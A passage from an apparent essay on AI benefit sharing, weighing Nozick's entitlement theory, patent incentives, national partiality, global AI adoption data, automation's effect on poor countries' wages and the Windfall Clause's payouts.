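The comparison is weaker for materials. Anyone could buy the researcher's chemicals, but the chips that train leading models are scarce, and heavy demand from a few companies may raise the price of a hospital's computers. This is less of a problem for Nozick than it looks, because the chips' makers were entitled to sell them to the highest bidder, and high prices help pay for new factories. His proviso might apply if one company bought almost the whole supply, but he expected this to be very rare because the price of what was left would keep rising.

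Training data poses a harder problem for a company's claim to own its model. Copying a novel takes nothing away from its readers, but the novel, unlike unclaimed land, may already have an owner. If authors own their texts, a company that used pirated copies has a flawed claim to what it built and owes compensation. If nobody can own a text, because copying it deprives no one of anything, the company has no obvious complaint when somebody copies its model. It could still keep the model secret, since breaking into its computers would violate its ownership of them, but that right is much weaker than a right to stop everyone else from using the same idea.

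Unlike the researcher's patients, a translator who loses her job to AI is clearly worse off than before. Nozick's proviso does not count losses from competition, which is reasonable when a second bakery opens across the street and the first baker can find other work. It is much less reasonable if AGI does nearly every job for less than it costs to feed a person. People with nothing to sell could once have farmed or foraged on unowned land, but other people own that land now. Nozick defends private property partly because it gives people more choice of employers. If most jobs disappeared, many people might be worse off than if nobody had ever claimed the land, and the proviso would then limit every landowner's rights.

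Even so, it would require very little. The socialist Charles Fourier thought civilisation owed everyone a guaranteed minimum because it had taken away their freedom to gather, graze animals and hunt. Nozick replied that it owed compensation only to people it had left worse off overall, if there were any. An unemployed translator could therefore demand only enough to live as well as a forager, which might mean food and shelter but not a share of AI profits.

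Nozick's theory also gives inventors weaker rights than they might expect. He thought a patent should not stop someone who independently invents the same thing from using or selling it. But once people know about an invention, they rarely try to reinvent it, so nobody can tell who would have invented it independently. He therefore suggested that patents should last roughly as long as someone else would have taken to make the discovery. Leading AI companies often match each other's results within months, so under this rule a patent on a new training method might last less than a year.

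### Do inventors deserve their gains?

Being entitled to something is different from deserving it. A lottery winner is entitled to her prize, but she did nothing to deserve it. Many people think inventors have the stronger claim of deserving their rewards, because they worked hard and used rare skills to make something valuable. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that luck egalitarianism partly supports this view. If people shouldn't suffer for bad luck they didn't choose, perhaps they should benefit from effort and skill they chose to use.

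But discovery also involves luck. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention penicillin, which came from a stray Petri dish, and X-rays, which a physicist noticed because a screen was glowing. Skill still played a part, since Alexander Fleming had to realise that the mould in his dish mattered. But if ten equally able teams each spend five years on a different approach, and only one approach works, luck decides which team wins, and the winners have shown no more effort or skill than the other nine teams. The winners may reply that all ten accepted the same gamble. That is a fair answer to the losing teams because they agreed to the gamble, but most of the world never did.

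Desert also gives the owners of a company little support for keeping the benefits. An engineer can claim to deserve a reward for solving a hard problem, but a man who inherited his shares can't make that claim about his dividends. Under Nozick's theory, inheriting the shares is enough to entitle him to the dividends. Nozick even asked whether people who made things without any effort, like the cartoon characters in *Yellow Submarine* who leave flowers wherever they walk, would have a weaker claim to what they made. Anyone who thinks their claim would be just as strong must base it on something other than effort.

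### Would anyone invent without a return?

The economic argument for letting inventors keep their gains is about incentives, not rights or desert. As Nordhaus (1967) explains in *The Optimal Life of a Patent*, information costs much more to produce than to copy. If rivals can copy an invention at once, its inventor may never recover the cost, so companies may avoid the research or keep their results secret. A patent lets the inventor charge a high price for some years, but that price shuts out people who could have paid what the product costs to make.

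Nordhaus modelled this trade-off in a 1969 book, and Budish, Roin and Williams (2016) give a simplified version in *Patents and Research Investments*. A company goes ahead with a project if:

chance of success × years of monopoly × yearly profit ≥ cost of the research

Longer patents make more projects worthwhile, but they also keep prices high for inventions that companies would have made anyway. The best length is the one at which the harm from an extra year of high prices would equal the good from the new inventions it encouraged.

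To see how this works, take 100 possible inventions that are all certain to succeed and will be useful for 40 years. Each earns $10 million a year while it is under patent. Its total yearly value to society is $15 million during the patent and $20 million afterwards, when competition brings the price down. Ninety of the inventions cost $50 million each to develop, eight cost $100 million and two cost $200 million. Ignoring interest, the results are:

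| Length of patent | Inventions made | Value to society after research costs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $0 |
| 5 years | 90 | $65.3 billion |
| 10 years | 98 | $68.2 billion |
| 20 years | 100 | $64.3 billion |

In a hypothetical case with 100 possible inventions, nobody invents anything without patents, which supports the inventors' argument for them. But 20-year patents leave society worse off than 10-year patents, even though they produce all 100 inventions instead of 98. The two extra inventions are worth $1 billion together, while another ten years of high prices for the other 98 costs $4.9 billion.

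The incentive argument justifies only a return large enough to get the work done. Arditti (1966), in *A Word on Optimal Patent Life*, proposed varying the length of patents so that each inventor would receive the return needed to begin the project "and no more". The incentive argument also depends on what everybody else gains from the invention, so an owner who relies on it can't say that other people's interests are irrelevant.

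Nobody knows how large the return has to be. *First Mover Advantages and Optimal Patent Protection* (Scherer, 2015) describes a survey of 25 British companies, which expected to cut research by only 8 per cent if they had to license all their patents at reasonable rates. In a survey of 100 American companies, about 14 per cent of inventions depended on patents. These are averages, and drug companies depend on patents much more than most. In other industries, inventors often profit because they are first. They can keep some details secret, they gain experience that lowers their costs, and customers come to trust their brand.

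Studies of changes in patent law haven't settled the question either. Japan strengthened its patents in 1988, and researchers found no sign that Japanese companies did more research as a result. A study of 60 countries over 150 years reached a similar conclusion. But a change in one country's law may matter little to a company that sells worldwide, and Budish and colleagues conclude that there is essentially no credible evidence on how far longer patents increase research. Boldrin and Levine (2016) make a theoretical argument in *IP and Market Size* that protection should become weaker as markets grow. That seems to apply to AI, which companies can sell almost everywhere.

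AI companies rely more on secrecy, scale and speed than on patents, so their incentive to build AI depends mostly on how much profit they can expect to keep. Suppose an investor has a 50 per cent chance of turning $100 billion into $300 billion and otherwise loses it all. Her expected return is $150 billion. If she had to give away a fifth of the $300 billion, she would still expect $120 billion and might well invest. If she had to give away half, she would expect only $75 billion and would refuse. A large duty to share can therefore deter investment, but a modest one need not stop anybody from building AI. If companies are racing dangerously, slightly smaller profits could even help by weakening the incentive to race.

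### Does owning yourself let you own other things?

Libertarians often trace property back to self-ownership. They argue that you own your body and your labour, so you own what you make with them, and a government that takes it is in effect forcing you to work. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite three critics of the step from owning yourself to owning things, G. A. Cohen, Barbara Fried and Jeremy Waldron. A right over yourself is mainly about how others may treat you, while a right over a field requires everyone else, including people not yet born, to stay off it. Libertarians have to explain how one person can impose this new duty on them all just by ploughing the field.

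A woman builds a boat from driftwood from a beach that the whole village uses. Because she owns herself, nobody had the right to force her to build it, but that alone doesn't explain why the other villagers must now leave the wood alone. She can say that anyone who takes the boat also takes weeks of her work. That is a good reason to let her keep it or to pay her for it, but a much weaker reason to let her charge whatever she likes when the village floods.

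Libertarians can reply, as Nozick points out, that people who believe in collective ownership also need to explain where it comes from. If a country's citizens jointly own its oil, for example, someone has to say why outsiders don't. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh avoid part of this problem because they think everyone has a claim to benefit from AI, which is less than owning it. Private property can still be a good idea even if a natural right to exclude others is hard to justify. The difficulty suggests that we should justify property rules by how well they serve the people who have to obey them, and such rules can come with conditions, including taxes.

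### How much do Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede?

The universal benefit claim allows inventors and investors to get more than others. It rules out only a moral right to keep everything. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that costs, effort, skill and larger contributions can justify larger returns.

This grants an ordinary company nearly everything it would ask for. Few companies want all the benefits for themselves, and any company with satisfied customers has already shared some. If AGI earned its owners $10 trillion and they sent a dollar to each of eight billion people, they would give up less than 0.1 per cent of it. A dollar would fail the requirement that the benefit be significant, but so might $50 or $500, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give no way to tell how large a return to the owners is fair. Someone could accept their whole argument and still think that AI companies should keep almost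 all of their profits.

Nozick would reject even the dollar if governments could compel it. But, as with the duty to help others, an owner could agree that morality requires sharing and still insist that nobody may force it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh say little about force, so they and Nozick may disagree less on this point than it seems. The doubts about self-ownership matter more here than Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's claim about exclusive benefit. An AI company depends on courts and police to protect its contracts, computers and secrets, and it is hard to see why the people who pay for that protection may not require a tax in return.

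### Can a nation keep what its own choices produced?

A government can make the company's argument on behalf of a whole country. It might say that American universities, courts and investors helped to create American AI, so Americans may keep the gains. The political philosopher David Miller defends a careful version of this view in *Against Global Egalitarianism* (Miller, 2005). He thinks self-government means choosing between futures and living with the results. In a case like Rawls's, where one of two equally wealthy countries chooses to industrialise, keeping them equal would require constant transfers, and neither would gain from its good decisions or lose from its bad ones.

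The objection to Rawls's example, that the grandchildren had no part in the choice, applies here too. Among individuals, a state could in principle prevent unequal inheritances by taxing them at 100 per cent and giving every young adult the same sum. Miller answers that nations have no such moment of inheritance, because people are born and die all the time. One couldn't let countries become unequal for 30 years and then make them equal again for the next generation. Miller's answer shows that equality between countries would be hard to combine with self-government, but it doesn't make the result any fairer to the grandchildren.

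Miller also challenges the claim that nationality is "morally arbitrary". The phrase can mean that people don't choose their nationality, which is usually true, or that nationality shouldn't affect how we treat them, which still needs an argument. He is right that an unchosen feature can still matter. Nobody chooses to be born with a disability, yet most of us think a disabled person should get extra help. But disability is a reason to give a disadvantaged person more, while this argument uses nationality as a reason to give people less.

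Miller's positive case is based on relationships. If your own child goes missing, you drop everything and search. It is just as bad when a stranger's child goes missing, but you may only have to tell the police what you know. Miller thinks fellow citizens also have special ties, partly because they support each other through illness and unemployment. A government also acts with its citizens' money and authority, so it may have a duty, not just permission, to put them first. But a parent who searches only for their own child may not stop the police from looking for someone else's. Similarly, a government that equips its own clinics with AI first is showing ordinary partiality, but it needs a much better reason, such as a serious threat to its security, to prevent poorer countries from buying the technology.

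None of this gives rich countries a right to keep everything. Miller thinks global justice requires them to respect basic human rights everywhere, to avoid exploiting vulnerable people, and to give every community the chance to govern itself and pursue justice at home. He also observes that the wider the gap between rich and poor, the less the rich would notice the cost of fulfilling the poor's basic rights. AGI could make that duty very cheap to meet. *The cosmopolitan strikes back* (2011) describes his view as equality within a nation and sufficiency outside it. On that view, a teacher in Ghana who already has enough would have no claim to American gains.

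Sahar Akhtar (2009), reviewing Miller's *National Responsibility and Global Justice*, explains that Miller thinks nations can be responsible for past injustices partly because they inherit the benefits of what earlier generations did. On this view, Americans who claim the rewards of past investments in science must also answer for past wrongs. Brooks, in *Remedial Responsibilities Beyond Nations*, adds that on Miller's theory a nation may have to help another even if it did nothing to cause the problem.

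*A Critique of David Miller's Like Minded Group and Cooperative Practice Models* argues that only individuals are ever responsible. If so, citizens are not to blame for what their country did, and an American who never worked on AI deserves no more credit for it than a Kenyan. Miller's view that nations can also be responsible is more plausible, because people do build institutions together over generations. But AI is a poor example of one nation's success, since it depends on foreign-trained engineers and Taiwanese factories.

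### What do the United States and China say they will share?

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 describes AI as a race for global dominance and puts American workers and national security first. It calls for exporting complete packages of American chips, models and software to countries that join an American alliance, while stopping advanced chips from reaching rivals. That December, President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China if the United States received 25 per cent of the money. Security can justify refusing to sell a chip, but it doesn't explain why giving the government a quarter of the money should make the sale acceptable.

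China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025, a few days after the United States published its AI plan. The Chinese plan describes AI as a potential global public good and promises help for developing countries. Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, and warned that the technology could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. American export controls give China an obvious interest in making this argument. China has also used export controls itself. In October 2025 it tightened restrictions on rare earths, which chipmakers need, then suspended the new rules the following month.

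In February 2026, the American and Chinese governments endorsed a non-binding declaration at a summit in New Delhi that called for sharing the benefits of AI widely. A clinic in Ghana might gain a good deal from American or Chinese technology, but Ghana's government would be relying on a supplier that another state could order to withdraw. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has said that it would owe Ghanaians anything if their government turned the offer down.

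## Would markets spread the benefits anyway?

A clinic in Ghana might not need promises from foreign governments or companies if it could buy good AI cheaply. Many economists would expect this, because competition lowers prices and sellers earn more by reaching more customers. If ordinary trade will bring the benefits of AI to everyone, a duty to share them is unnecessary. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh could welcome that result, since they leave open how the benefits should reach people, so the objection is about whether anyone needs to do more.

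### How much do innovators keep?

The best evidence for the objection comes from *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), in which the economist Nordhaus estimated how much of the value of innovation goes to the companies that produce it. Suppose a company finds a way to make a $100 lamp for $10 less. While it keeps charging $100, it keeps the whole saving. Once rivals copy the method and the price falls to $90, the saving goes to buyers.

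Nordhaus used data on productivity, prices and profits in American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001. He estimated that producers captured about 7 per cent of the value of an innovation at first, and that this share shrank by about a fifth each year. Over the life of an innovation, they kept about 2.2 per cent. Most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices.

AI companies could keep more than this average share if rivals found it harder to catch up. If an innovation is worth the same amount every year and future years are discounted at 9 per cent, Nordhaus's starting share of 7 per cent and his rate of decline give producers about 2.2 per cent of the total value. If they instead started with 30 per cent and lost only a twentieth of their share each year, they would keep about 19 per cent, still leaving about four-fifths of the value to other people.

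But the estimate doesn't show who those other people are. Nordhaus studied American businesses, whose customers were mostly Americans with wages to spend. Producers could keep 2.2 per cent of AI's value while a billion people received none of the other 97.8 per cent. His result is a good reply to the fear that AI companies will keep nearly everything, but the universal benefit claim is about whether anybody is left out.

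### How far has AI already spread?

AI has become cheaper very quickly. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that matching the performance of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, cost $20 per million tokens (roughly 750,000 words) in November 2022 and 7 cents in October 2024. The price of the best models has not fallen nearly as fast, but many useful tasks don't need the best model.

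People have also taken up AI quickly. In October 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI said that 800 million people used it every week. These users made up about a tenth of the world's population, and many of them paid nothing.

Microsoft provides the broadest comparison between countries, estimating how many people aged 15 to 64 have used a generative AI product, meaning one that produces things like text and images. It adjusts anonymised data from its own software for differences in devices, internet access and population. Microsoft (2026), published in January, covers 2025, and Microsoft (2026), published in May, adds the first quarter of 2026. Blu Radio's *Colombia se consolida como el país líder de Sudamérica* reports that 18.8 per cent of the world's working-age population, or about a billion people, used generative AI in the second quarter.

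| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North's rate divided by South's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap has grown in percentage points, which Microsoft describes as a widening divide, but the ratio between North and South has barely changed. In the latest quarter, use grew slightly faster in the South relative to its starting level, by about 5.2 per cent compared with 4.7 per cent in the North. If the South kept adding 0.8 points a quarter, it would reach the North's current level in about four years. That would be fast for a major technology, though the North would have moved further ahead by then.

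Some claims about AI's spread conflict because they measure growth differently, in per cent or in percentage points. OpenAI reported in 2025 that use of ChatGPT was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest. If use rises from 1 to 2 per cent of the population in one country and from 40 to 50 per cent in another over the same period, it has grown four times as fast in the first, but the second has added ten times as many users per head.

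Microsoft's figures have several weaknesses. According to Forsal.pl's *AI dodatkowo pogłębia podział świata na bogatą północ i ubogie południe?*, they count a single visit to any of 19 AI tools as use, so they don't distinguish someone who tried a tool once from someone who relies on AI every day. They also include Singapore and the United Arab Emirates in the "North". The estimates are less certain for Russia, Iran and parts of China, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI*.

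China matters most because of its size. Microsoft put its rate at 16.4 per cent in early 2026, well below the rate implied by official Chinese statistics. ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille* reports that Microsoft plans to count more AI services, which should raise the Chinese figure in particular. China has nearly a quarter of the working-age people in the group Microsoft seems to mean by the South. If China's true rate were twice Microsoft's estimate, the South's rate would rise by about four points and the gap would shrink by about a third. The higher rate would be good news for China, but it would not mean that anyone in Malawi had gained access.

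### Who is still missing?

People in richer countries tend to use AI more. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Microsoft's method, reports a strong correlation between the share of people using AI and GDP. Anthropic instead compares each country's share of the use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, with that country's share of the world's working-age population. In September 2025 it found that countries with 1 per cent more GDP per person used Claude about 0.7 per cent more per person. These correlations can't show that low income itself keeps people from using AI, because poor countries also tend to have fewer power lines and schools.

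Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI, which it lists as electricity, an internet connection and computing. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882. In 2023, more than 140 years later, about 666 million people still had no electricity at home, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa, even though governments had spent heavily to connect rural areas where companies saw little profit. According to the International Telecommunication Union, 94 per cent of people in high-income countries used the internet in 2025, compared with 23 per cent in low-income countries.

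Language is a separate barrier. Microsoft found lower AI use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text, even after adjusting for income and internet access. Companies improve their products in other languages when they expect enough customers. Microsoft partly credits better performance in Asian languages for rapid growth in AI use in South Korea, Thailand and Japan. IT-Online's *SA holds its own as global AI adoption accelerates* (2026) describes a project by a Microsoft laboratory and the Masakhane African Languages Hub to build the missing data and models for African languages. Companies have little commercial reason to serve speakers of a small language who have little money, so those speakers may have to rely on projects like this.

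Competition has helped some people whom the largest American companies serve less well. The Decoder reports that use of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek is two to four times higher in Africa than elsewhere. DeepSeek lets others run and adapt its models, which makes it easier for a company in Nairobi, for example, to offer a cheap service. The company would still need computers to run them, and researchers at the University of Oxford counted only 32 countries with data centres specialised for AI in 2025. Users can rely on a data centre abroad, but then the payments for computing leave the country.

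The objection is largely right about consumer use in places that already have electricity, internet access and a widely spoken language. Hundreds of millions of people have gained access to AI without anyone accepting a moral duty to provide it. The objection is much weaker for people who lack those things, because cheaper AI does not lower the cost of building power lines.

### Does using AI mean gaining from it?

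Data on use can't show how much anyone benefits. Microsoft's analysis of conversations with its Copilot assistant, as Blu Radio describes it, found that people in the South were more likely than the world average to use AI for learning. Questions about schoolwork were 32.3 per cent more common there, and learning new skills independently was 29.2 per cent more common. People in the North more often used it for advice and shopping. More use for learning doesn't necessarily mean more benefit, because a student may use a chatbot to understand an essay question or to avoid writing the essay. Trials that measured results, such as the one with Kenyan business owners, found that some users did worse.

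Microsoft's figures also leave out people who gain from AI without using it, and they include users who lose more than they gain. The translator in the earlier example, who gets a free app but loses her livelihood, would still count as a user.

Usage rates are an even poorer guide to who earns the profits. Microsoft estimated that 70.1 per cent of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used AI in early 2026, compared with 31.3 per cent in the United States, which ranked 21st. Yet American companies own most of the leading models. A country where most people use AI can still depend on paying foreign companies for it, and it has little power to tax what those companies earn there.

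### How can a country lose while prices fall?

A whole country could be in the translator's position. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, explain how this could happen. Many poor countries own few machines and earn their place in world trade by supplying cheap labour. Suppose one of them exports shirts and uses the money to import food:

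1. Companies in rich countries develop machines that can sew shirts with very few workers.
2. Demand for the poor country's workers falls, so it has to sell its shirts for less.
3. Each shirt now buys less imported food. Economists call this a worsening of the country's terms of trade, meaning the price of what it exports relative to what it imports.
4. The world produces more in total, but the extra income goes to people who own the machines or have the skills to use them, most of whom live elsewhere.

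Korinek and Stiglitz use a standard model of production to work out when the workers lose. World output depends on the amount of capital, *K*, and labour, *L*:

output = *K*^α × *L*^(1 − α)

Capital here includes people's skills as well as machines. Its owners receive a share α of total income, and workers without special skills receive the rest. Automation raises α because capital takes over tasks that workers used to do. Suppose there are two units of capital for every worker, and automation raises α from 0.3 to 0.4.

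| Per worker | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 1.23 | 1.32 | +7% |
| Worker's wage | 0.86 | 0.79 | −8% |
| Capital owners' income | 0.37 | 0.53 | +43% |

The model measures wages by the consumer goods they can buy, so the 8 per cent loss already accounts for everything that automation makes cheaper. A shirtmaker would still be worse off, and if her country had no other source of income, the whole country would be 8 per cent poorer.

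Automation has two opposite effects on wages in this model. It displaces workers from some tasks, but it also makes the economy more productive, which raises demand for the work that remains. The second effect is larger when capital is plentiful. With ten units of capital per worker instead of two, the same change in α would raise wages by 8 per cent. For a small amount of automation, workers lose if:

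*K* ÷ *L* < e^(1 ÷ (1 − α))

When α is 0.3, the threshold is about 4.2 units of capital per worker. These units are specific to the model, so readers can't use data on a country's machinery to tell whether its workers will lose.

Countries that export raw materials could suffer in a similar way. If AI helps companies use less oil, an oil exporter may earn less, even though the change is good for the climate. But an exporter of rare earth metals, which many electronics require, might do very well. Korinek and Stiglitz also expect some developing countries to gain from AI, perhaps including China, which has enough capital and skill that it no longer depends on cheap labour.

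If all the winners and losers lived in one country, its government could tax the winners and compensate the losers. Korinek and Stiglitz think such a tax might do little economic damage, because many owners would gain without having helped create the innovation. But no institution can tax an American machine owner to compensate a Bangladeshi shirtmaker. Like outcome C in the earlier example, automation could pass the Kaldor–Hicks test and still leave the poorest group with less than before.

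### How likely is that to happen?

Most countries are less exposed than the poor country in the simple model, which earns all its income from exports. Real countries also grow food, build houses and cut hair for their own people. If exports make up a fifth of a country's income and their value falls by 8 per cent, the country directly loses only 1.6 per cent of its income. Even that would hurt people who were already poor, and displaced shirtmakers looking for other jobs could push down wages elsewhere in the country.

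AI can also raise demand for labour. Korinek and Stiglitz compare some AI tools to microscopes and thermometers, which helped people do their jobs better instead of replacing them. A rural nurse with a good diagnostic system may become more useful because she can treat patients who would otherwise need a doctor. Poor countries have few doctors and engineers, so cheap expertise might be worth more to them than to rich countries. Diagnostic systems would still have to work well in ordinary clinics, which trials have not yet reliably shown.

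Workers may also benefit over time, because higher returns encourage people to build more machines, and workers with more machines usually produce and earn more. In the simplest version of Korinek and Stiglitz's model, with only capital and labour, workers are eventually better off if the return investors demand doesn't change. This result may not hold once the model includes something that people can't make more of, such as land or minerals. Its owners may then take all the gains and more, leaving workers permanently worse off. Skilled workers could likewise gain at the expense of unskilled ones.

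In most recent forecasts, poor countries gain from AI, but less than rich countries do. *The Global Impact of AI: Mind the Gap*, a 2025 working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), models countries that differ in their industries, their preparation for using AI, and their access to it. It estimates that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income countries. Better preparation and access would narrow the difference but probably not remove it.

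*The Next Great Divergence* (2025), a UN Development Programme report on Asia and the Pacific, gives a similar warning. It says AI could add about two percentage points to the region's annual growth, but that unmanaged AI could reverse a long decline in inequality between countries. The World Trade Organization's *World Trade Report 2025* is more optimistic. It estimates that AI could raise incomes in low-income countries by 15 per cent by 2040 if they adopted it widely and halved their gap in digital infrastructure with rich countries. Halving that gap would take a large investment that markets may not make unaided.

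Even if every country's economy grows as forecast, some people may not benefit. Suppose AI adds 4 per cent to incomes in a country where people earn an average of $50,000 a year and 2 per cent in a country where they earn $1,000. The average person gains $2,000 in the first country and $20 in the second. Both countries benefit, but $20 a year is about five cents a day, and some people in the poorer country will gain less than that or lose income. This would probably not meet the requirement that each person benefit significantly.

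The evidence on income is therefore much less reassuring than the evidence on consumer use. Poor countries might well grow faster because of AI, and the model in which they lose depends on conditions that may not hold. But falling prices don't guarantee that they will gain, and most of the profits will go to people who already own capital.

### Would AGI spread like earlier technologies?

Past technologies spread largely because people had wages to spend on them. A textile worker in nineteenth-century Manchester could buy cheaper cloth because factory owners still needed her labour. Korinek and Stiglitz think the Industrial Revolution eventually benefited workers because it increased demand for their labour, which also gave them more political power. AGI might not increase demand for labour in this way. Nordhaus's result also depends on that demand, because lower prices benefit only people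 who have money to spend. If AGI cut the price of everything a farm labourer buys by 90 per cent but her income by 95 per cent, she could buy only half as much as before.

Korinek and Stiglitz consider an extreme case in which machines can do everything workers do. Employers would then pay a person no more than it cost to use a machine for the same job. As companies built more machines, that cost would fall and wages would fall with it, until the return on machines became too low to attract more investment. Wages would not rise as machines became more productive. In the long run, all the gains from higher productivity would go to the owners of natural resources.

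A farmer who owned fertile land could become rich in that economy, while a labourer who owned nothing might depend on her family, charity or the state. AGI might not produce such an extreme economy, because people may always prefer humans for some work, such as childcare or live music. Governments could also tax the owners and pay everyone an income, but a poor country with few owners to tax would need money from abroad.

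All three forecasts concern AI that mainly makes existing workers and industries more productive, as earlier technologies did, so none of them describes this kind of economy. Reaching a billion users in under four years is good evidence that companies can distribute a cheap digital product widely, but it is very little help in predicting how people would earn a living if the product could do their jobs.

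## What would the standard require of companies and governments?

If AI did most paid work, people would need an income as well as cheap software. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh leave open how the benefits should reach everyone, so companies and governments have to choose a method. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a 2025 report by Dennis, Manning and colleagues for the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes three things that could be shared across borders: the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and money. Which of these is most useful depends on the recipient. A government that wants to stop depending on foreign suppliers needs computers and engineers, while a family that can't afford food would do better with cash.

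### Sharing the resources for building AI

The resources needed to develop advanced AI include computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of how to train a model. Governments could set up a shared pool of computers, much as European countries pooled money for the physics laboratory CERN. Companies could publish more of their methods or pay to train engineers abroad.

This kind of sharing is the best answer to the worry about domination. A foreign company that supplies AI to all of a country's hospitals has much less power over that country's government if local engineers can run a replacement. Sharing also fits the principle of fair play, since a company that relied on published research would be adding to public knowledge in return.

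But it reaches few people directly, and each resource is of little use without the others. Dennis and colleagues cite a report that only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022, so a training grant may end up helping a company in California. This approach can also be a poor way to meet urgent needs. For $10 million, a government could buy roughly 300 leading AI chips, or a year of the HIV drug lenacapavir for 250,000 people at its planned generic price. The drug should usually come first on human rights grounds.

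### Sharing access to finished systems

Companies can share access by offering free versions, charging less in poorer countries, or publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that others can run it. The argument from beneficence supports this because serving one more person often costs little. The human rights argument supports it only where the system is the best available way to secure something essential, such as a diagnosis in a clinic without a doctor.

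In January 2025, a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere. Dennis and colleagues calculate that this was at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries. Netflix and Microsoft already charge less in some countries, but Dennis and colleagues doubt that AI companies will cut prices much. Some AI companies were losing money, and customers in rich countries could get the lower price by using software to hide their location.

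The losses may matter less than they seem. Suppose a user costs $3 a month to serve and would pay $5 but not $20. The company gains $2 a month by charging her $5, even if it is losing money overall, as long as it has spare computing capacity and its richer customers keep paying $20. To serve someone who can pay only $1, the company would need a subsidy or a moral reason. Government support has been small so far. Between January 2020 and September 2023, the Export-Import Bank of the United States authorised nearly $8 million to help other countries buy American AI.

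Lower prices don't help people without electricity or an internet connection, and the trials in Kenya and Sierra Leone suggest that weaker users may gain little. Politics also limits access. In January 2025, OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, Russia, Iran or four other countries, which together have about a fifth of the world's population. Some of their governments would have blocked it anyway. But if OpenAI intends to benefit all of humanity, it will have to reach more than a billion people in some way other than through its app.

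### Sharing money

Recipients can spend money on whatever they need most, including AI. Money is the only one of the three that directly replaces lost wages. It fits the arguments that people are owed payment because they contributed to AI, share its risks or own the earth in common. *Democratising AI* (2023) describes profit sharing partly as compensation for the human labour and creativity behind AI, including centuries of work later used as training data.

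A country that receives a large yearly payment may still depend on whoever sends it, and a farmer can't use her share to buy a reliable electricity grid. If a company pays people directly, foreigners decide who gets what in another country. If it pays their government, officials may keep the money or use it to reward their supporters.

Rich countries could tax AI profits and increase foreign aid, since the necessary institutions already exist, but they have rarely been that generous. The United Nations wants rich countries to give 0.7 per cent of national income in aid, and Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 did so in 2023. In slides published by the Bank of England, the economist Korinek says the problem of distributing income after AGI is most severe at the global level.

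### How much would the Windfall Clause pay?

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies make a binding promise to donate part of any extremely large profits. They would sign it before any of them had a serious prospect of earning such profits. Under the paper's preliminary rates, a company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of world economic output, 1 per cent on those between 0.1 and 1 per cent, 20 per cent on those between 1 and 10 per cent, and 50 per cent on anything above that.

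Suppose a company's yearly profits equal 5 per cent of world output. World output is now roughly $120 trillion, so its profits would be about $6 trillion.

| Profits as a share of world output | Profits in this band | Rate | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | $120 billion | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | $1,080 billion | 1% | $10.8 billion |
| 1% to 5% | $4,800 billion | 20% | $960 billion |
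| Total | $6,000 billion | 16.2% on average | $970.8 billion |

Dividing this equally among eight billion people would give each person about $121 a year, or 33 cents a day, and leave the company with just over $5 trillion. For someone living on $3 a day, 33 cents is slightly more than the poorest group gained in outcome D of the worked example, which seemed too little to count as significant. If the whole sum went to the poorest tenth of the world instead, each of those 800 million people would get about $1,213 a year, which would more than double an income of $3 a day, but nobody else would get anything directly.

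No company today makes anywhere near $6 trillion in profit. Alphabet, which owns Google, made a profit of about $132 billion in 2025, mostly from advertising. If the clause covered all of its profits, Alphabet would be just over the threshold and owe about $120 million, or 1.5 cents for each person in the world. OpenAI lost money in 2025, so it would owe nothing.

The rates would also raise far less if several companies shared the gains. If five companies each earned 1 per cent of world output, their combined profits would still be $6 trillion, but each would owe only $10.8 billion. The total would be $54 billion, or less than $7 per person, instead of the $970.8 billion a single company would owe. A company could therefore save hundreds of billions of dollars by splitting itself up. Companies that reinvested all their income and reported no profit would also owe nothing, however rich their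 shareholders became. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that companies might use loopholes or accounting tricks, and say the clause would need careful drafting and monitoring.

Many people would prefer governments to tax such profits, because voters can remove a government that spends the money badly. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall, but they argue that persuading one company is easier than persuading a political majority, and that the clause could send money abroad, which most taxes don't. A company's tax bill could also reduce what it owed under the clause. Their argument is reasonable while governments are doing little, but it would be less reasonable for a company to cite its promise as a reason not to be taxed.

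### Why hasn't anyone signed it?

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that signing early would cost a company little. In their example, a company has a 1 per cent chance of making $5 trillion a year from 2060, when it would owe $488 billion a year. They value the promise at about $650 million because the payments are distant and unlikely. That is roughly 60 per cent more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. Their stated discount rate of 10 per cent actually gives about $1.1 billion, which is still modest for a large company.

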